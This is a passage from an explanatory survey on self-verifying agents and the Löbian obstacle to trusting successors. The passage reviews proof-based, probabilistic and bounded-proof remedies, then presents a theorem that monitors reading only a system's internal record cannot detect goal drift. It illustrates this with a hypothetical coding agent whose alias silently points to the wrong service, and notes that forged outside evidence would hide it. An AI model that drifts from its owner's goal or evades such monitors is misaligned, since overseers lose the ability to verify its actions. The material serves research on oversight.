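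Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also described two infinite sequences of agents whose reasoning power, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), never falls below a level set at the start. *Vingean Reflection*, an online survey of open problems, reports that later constructions avoid both the obstacle and endless delay. It does not treat them as a full solution, partly because they leave open how an agent can trust its own reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the successes cover only limited agents, such as satisficers, which look for a good enough plan instead of the best one.

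### Probability, limits and weaker arithmetic

An agent could also install a successor if it judges T very likely to be sound. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that he did not show that such agents would keep their properties over time. They sketch results of this kind for agents that maximize expected value.

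Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that T is unsound. If a thousand successive agents all use T, that risk stays at 1 in 10,000, because they share the same possible flaw. If each used a new theory with its own independent 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance that at least one was unsound would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The agent still needs a reason to believe the figure of 1 in 10,000. Using probabilities also does not always prevent endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares cite a probabilistic system in which the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form.

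*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proof-based agents depend on probabilities too. They must assume how likely different environments are, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This objection is fair for a proof that a road is dry, but much weaker for a proof about what a successor's code does.

Another option is to limit the length of the proofs that the successor may use. For any fixed limit, a consistent T can prove that no proof within the limit ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that, for standard theories, such a proof need not be enormously longer than the limit. But a single proof covering every limit would be a proof of T's consistency.

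In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed. He used it to show how two programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each program looks for a proof about what the other will do, so they can cooperate even if their code differs.

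Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's theorem because they contain less arithmetic. They cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, a fact that Gödel's self-referential construction relies on. An agent could use such a theory to check particular sums, but it would lose many general theorems, including some that make proofs about software practical.

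*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences, because they include the three facts behind Löb's theorem. It proposes two alternatives that avoid this problem, meant to model a rational agent's knowledge and beliefs.

Sergei Artemov has argued that people read too much into Gödel's second theorem. For a theory T, the theorem concerns the single statement "no proof in T ends in a contradiction". Artemov instead treats consistency as a series of claims, one for each proof. For Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, he describes a procedure that shows, for any given proof, that it does not end in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works.

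This does not let an agent approve its successor in advance. Even if T proves that every proof will pass the procedure, somebody still has to trust T before concluding that every proof is free of contradictions. The agent could run the procedure on each proof its successor presents, but then it would have to stay in place.

### Leaving the old gate in place

Most of the schemes covered so far avoid the obstacle because the gate does not approve its own replacement. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the client can install a new AI model behind the same gate, and the old checker examines each action the new model proposes. The checker does not have to predict what the new model will do or prove anything about T as a whole. But the old checker must keep examining every action, however slow or limited it becomes.

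*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a similar division, in which the second agent is allowed to think but not act, so the first has to approve only its conclusions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean being allowed to rewrite some parts of its code but not others.

A system can replace even its checker if the certificate claims less than soundness. Suppose a company wants a faster checker for the same theory, T. The old checker could require a proof in T that whenever the new one accepts a proof of φ, the old one would also accept some proof of φ. This compares two programs, so T does not have to prove its own soundness. Anyone who trusted the old checker then has the same reason to trust the new one.

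The same approach works for the payment agents if the specification requires every payment to have a valid proof in T rather than to be safe. The old agent can then certify its successor. People still have to assume that proofs in T are reliable, just as the compliance theorem for Proof-Carrying Contracts assumes sound checking. But this approach ties every later agent to T. Fallenstein and Soares want to allow much larger changes, such as an agent that spreads itself over many computers and no longer has one component in charge.

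People can also use a theory stronger than T to approve an upgrade. If they believe that T is sound, they assume little more by adding the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ", because those axioms are true whenever T is sound. A gate could use this stronger theory for installations while the payment agents use T. The gate could then approve any number of new payment agents, as long as none of them can install other agents or change the gate.

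*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Alan Turing's method of strengthening a theory by repeatedly adding an axiom that says the current theory is consistent, continuing even after infinitely many additions. With suitable choices, every true claim that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at some stage. Making those choices is hard because each stage beyond the finite ones needs a label, and no program can always distinguish valid labels from invalid ones.

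### Two runs with the same record

A stronger theory can help with proofs about a successor's code, but it doesn't show whether the successor is acting on the right thing in the world. Li and colleagues prove a separate limit on monitors that read only a system's internal record, which includes its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. They define drift as a difference between the goal a system is pursuing and the one its owner set.

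Their example is a coding agent whose task is to update service A. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. The alias leads to A in one run and to service B in another, but the agent receives exactly the same responses in both.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The two runs leave the same record, but only the second has drifted.
2. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict.
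3. The correct verdicts are different, so the monitor is wrong about one of the runs.

Neither a smarter monitor nor a committee of monitors that all read the same record helps. The argument does not depend on Gödel's theorem and would hold even for a monitor that could solve problems no computer can. It also applies to an agent that vets its replacement by reading the replacement's logs.

The remedy is information from outside the record that distinguishes the two runs. Li and colleagues give an exact condition. Let Z be the outside information. A rule that always gives the correct verdict from the record and Z exists if and only if

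any two possible runs with the same record and the same Z have the same correct verdict.

In the example, an authenticated statement that identifies the service behind the alias satisfies this condition. A second copy of the log does not, because it is the same in both runs. The condition guarantees only that a correct rule exists, so engineers still have to find a way to compute it and ensure that Z is genuine. If an attacker can forge the statement, the two runs may again look the same.

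The fraudulent supplier payment has the same structure, because the company's register would look the same whoever owned the account. The supplier's signature on the change would provide the missing outside information.

The theorem applies only where such a pair of runs is possible, and Li and colleagues say that engineers must establish this for each system. If the goal is just to produce a file that a given proof checker accepts, the record can show whether the goal was met, so no such pair exists. People then need to examine the specification and the checker beforehand, instead of supplying outside information during each run.

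For longer tasks, Li and colleagues calculate how often outside checks are needed. If each unit of work has at least a 0.95 probability of being correct when all earlier units are correct, checks are needed at least every 13 units to guarantee at least an even chance that all the work between two checks is correct. A 100-unit task would need eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with probability at least 0.99 and never spoils correct work, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

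Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems serving human purposes will always need human judgment. Their theorem about records does not establish this, because a sensor or an authenticated identity could supply the missing information automatically. Their argument is instead that somebody must have the authority to set the goal and approve changes to it, and they assume that this authority belongs to people or institutions.
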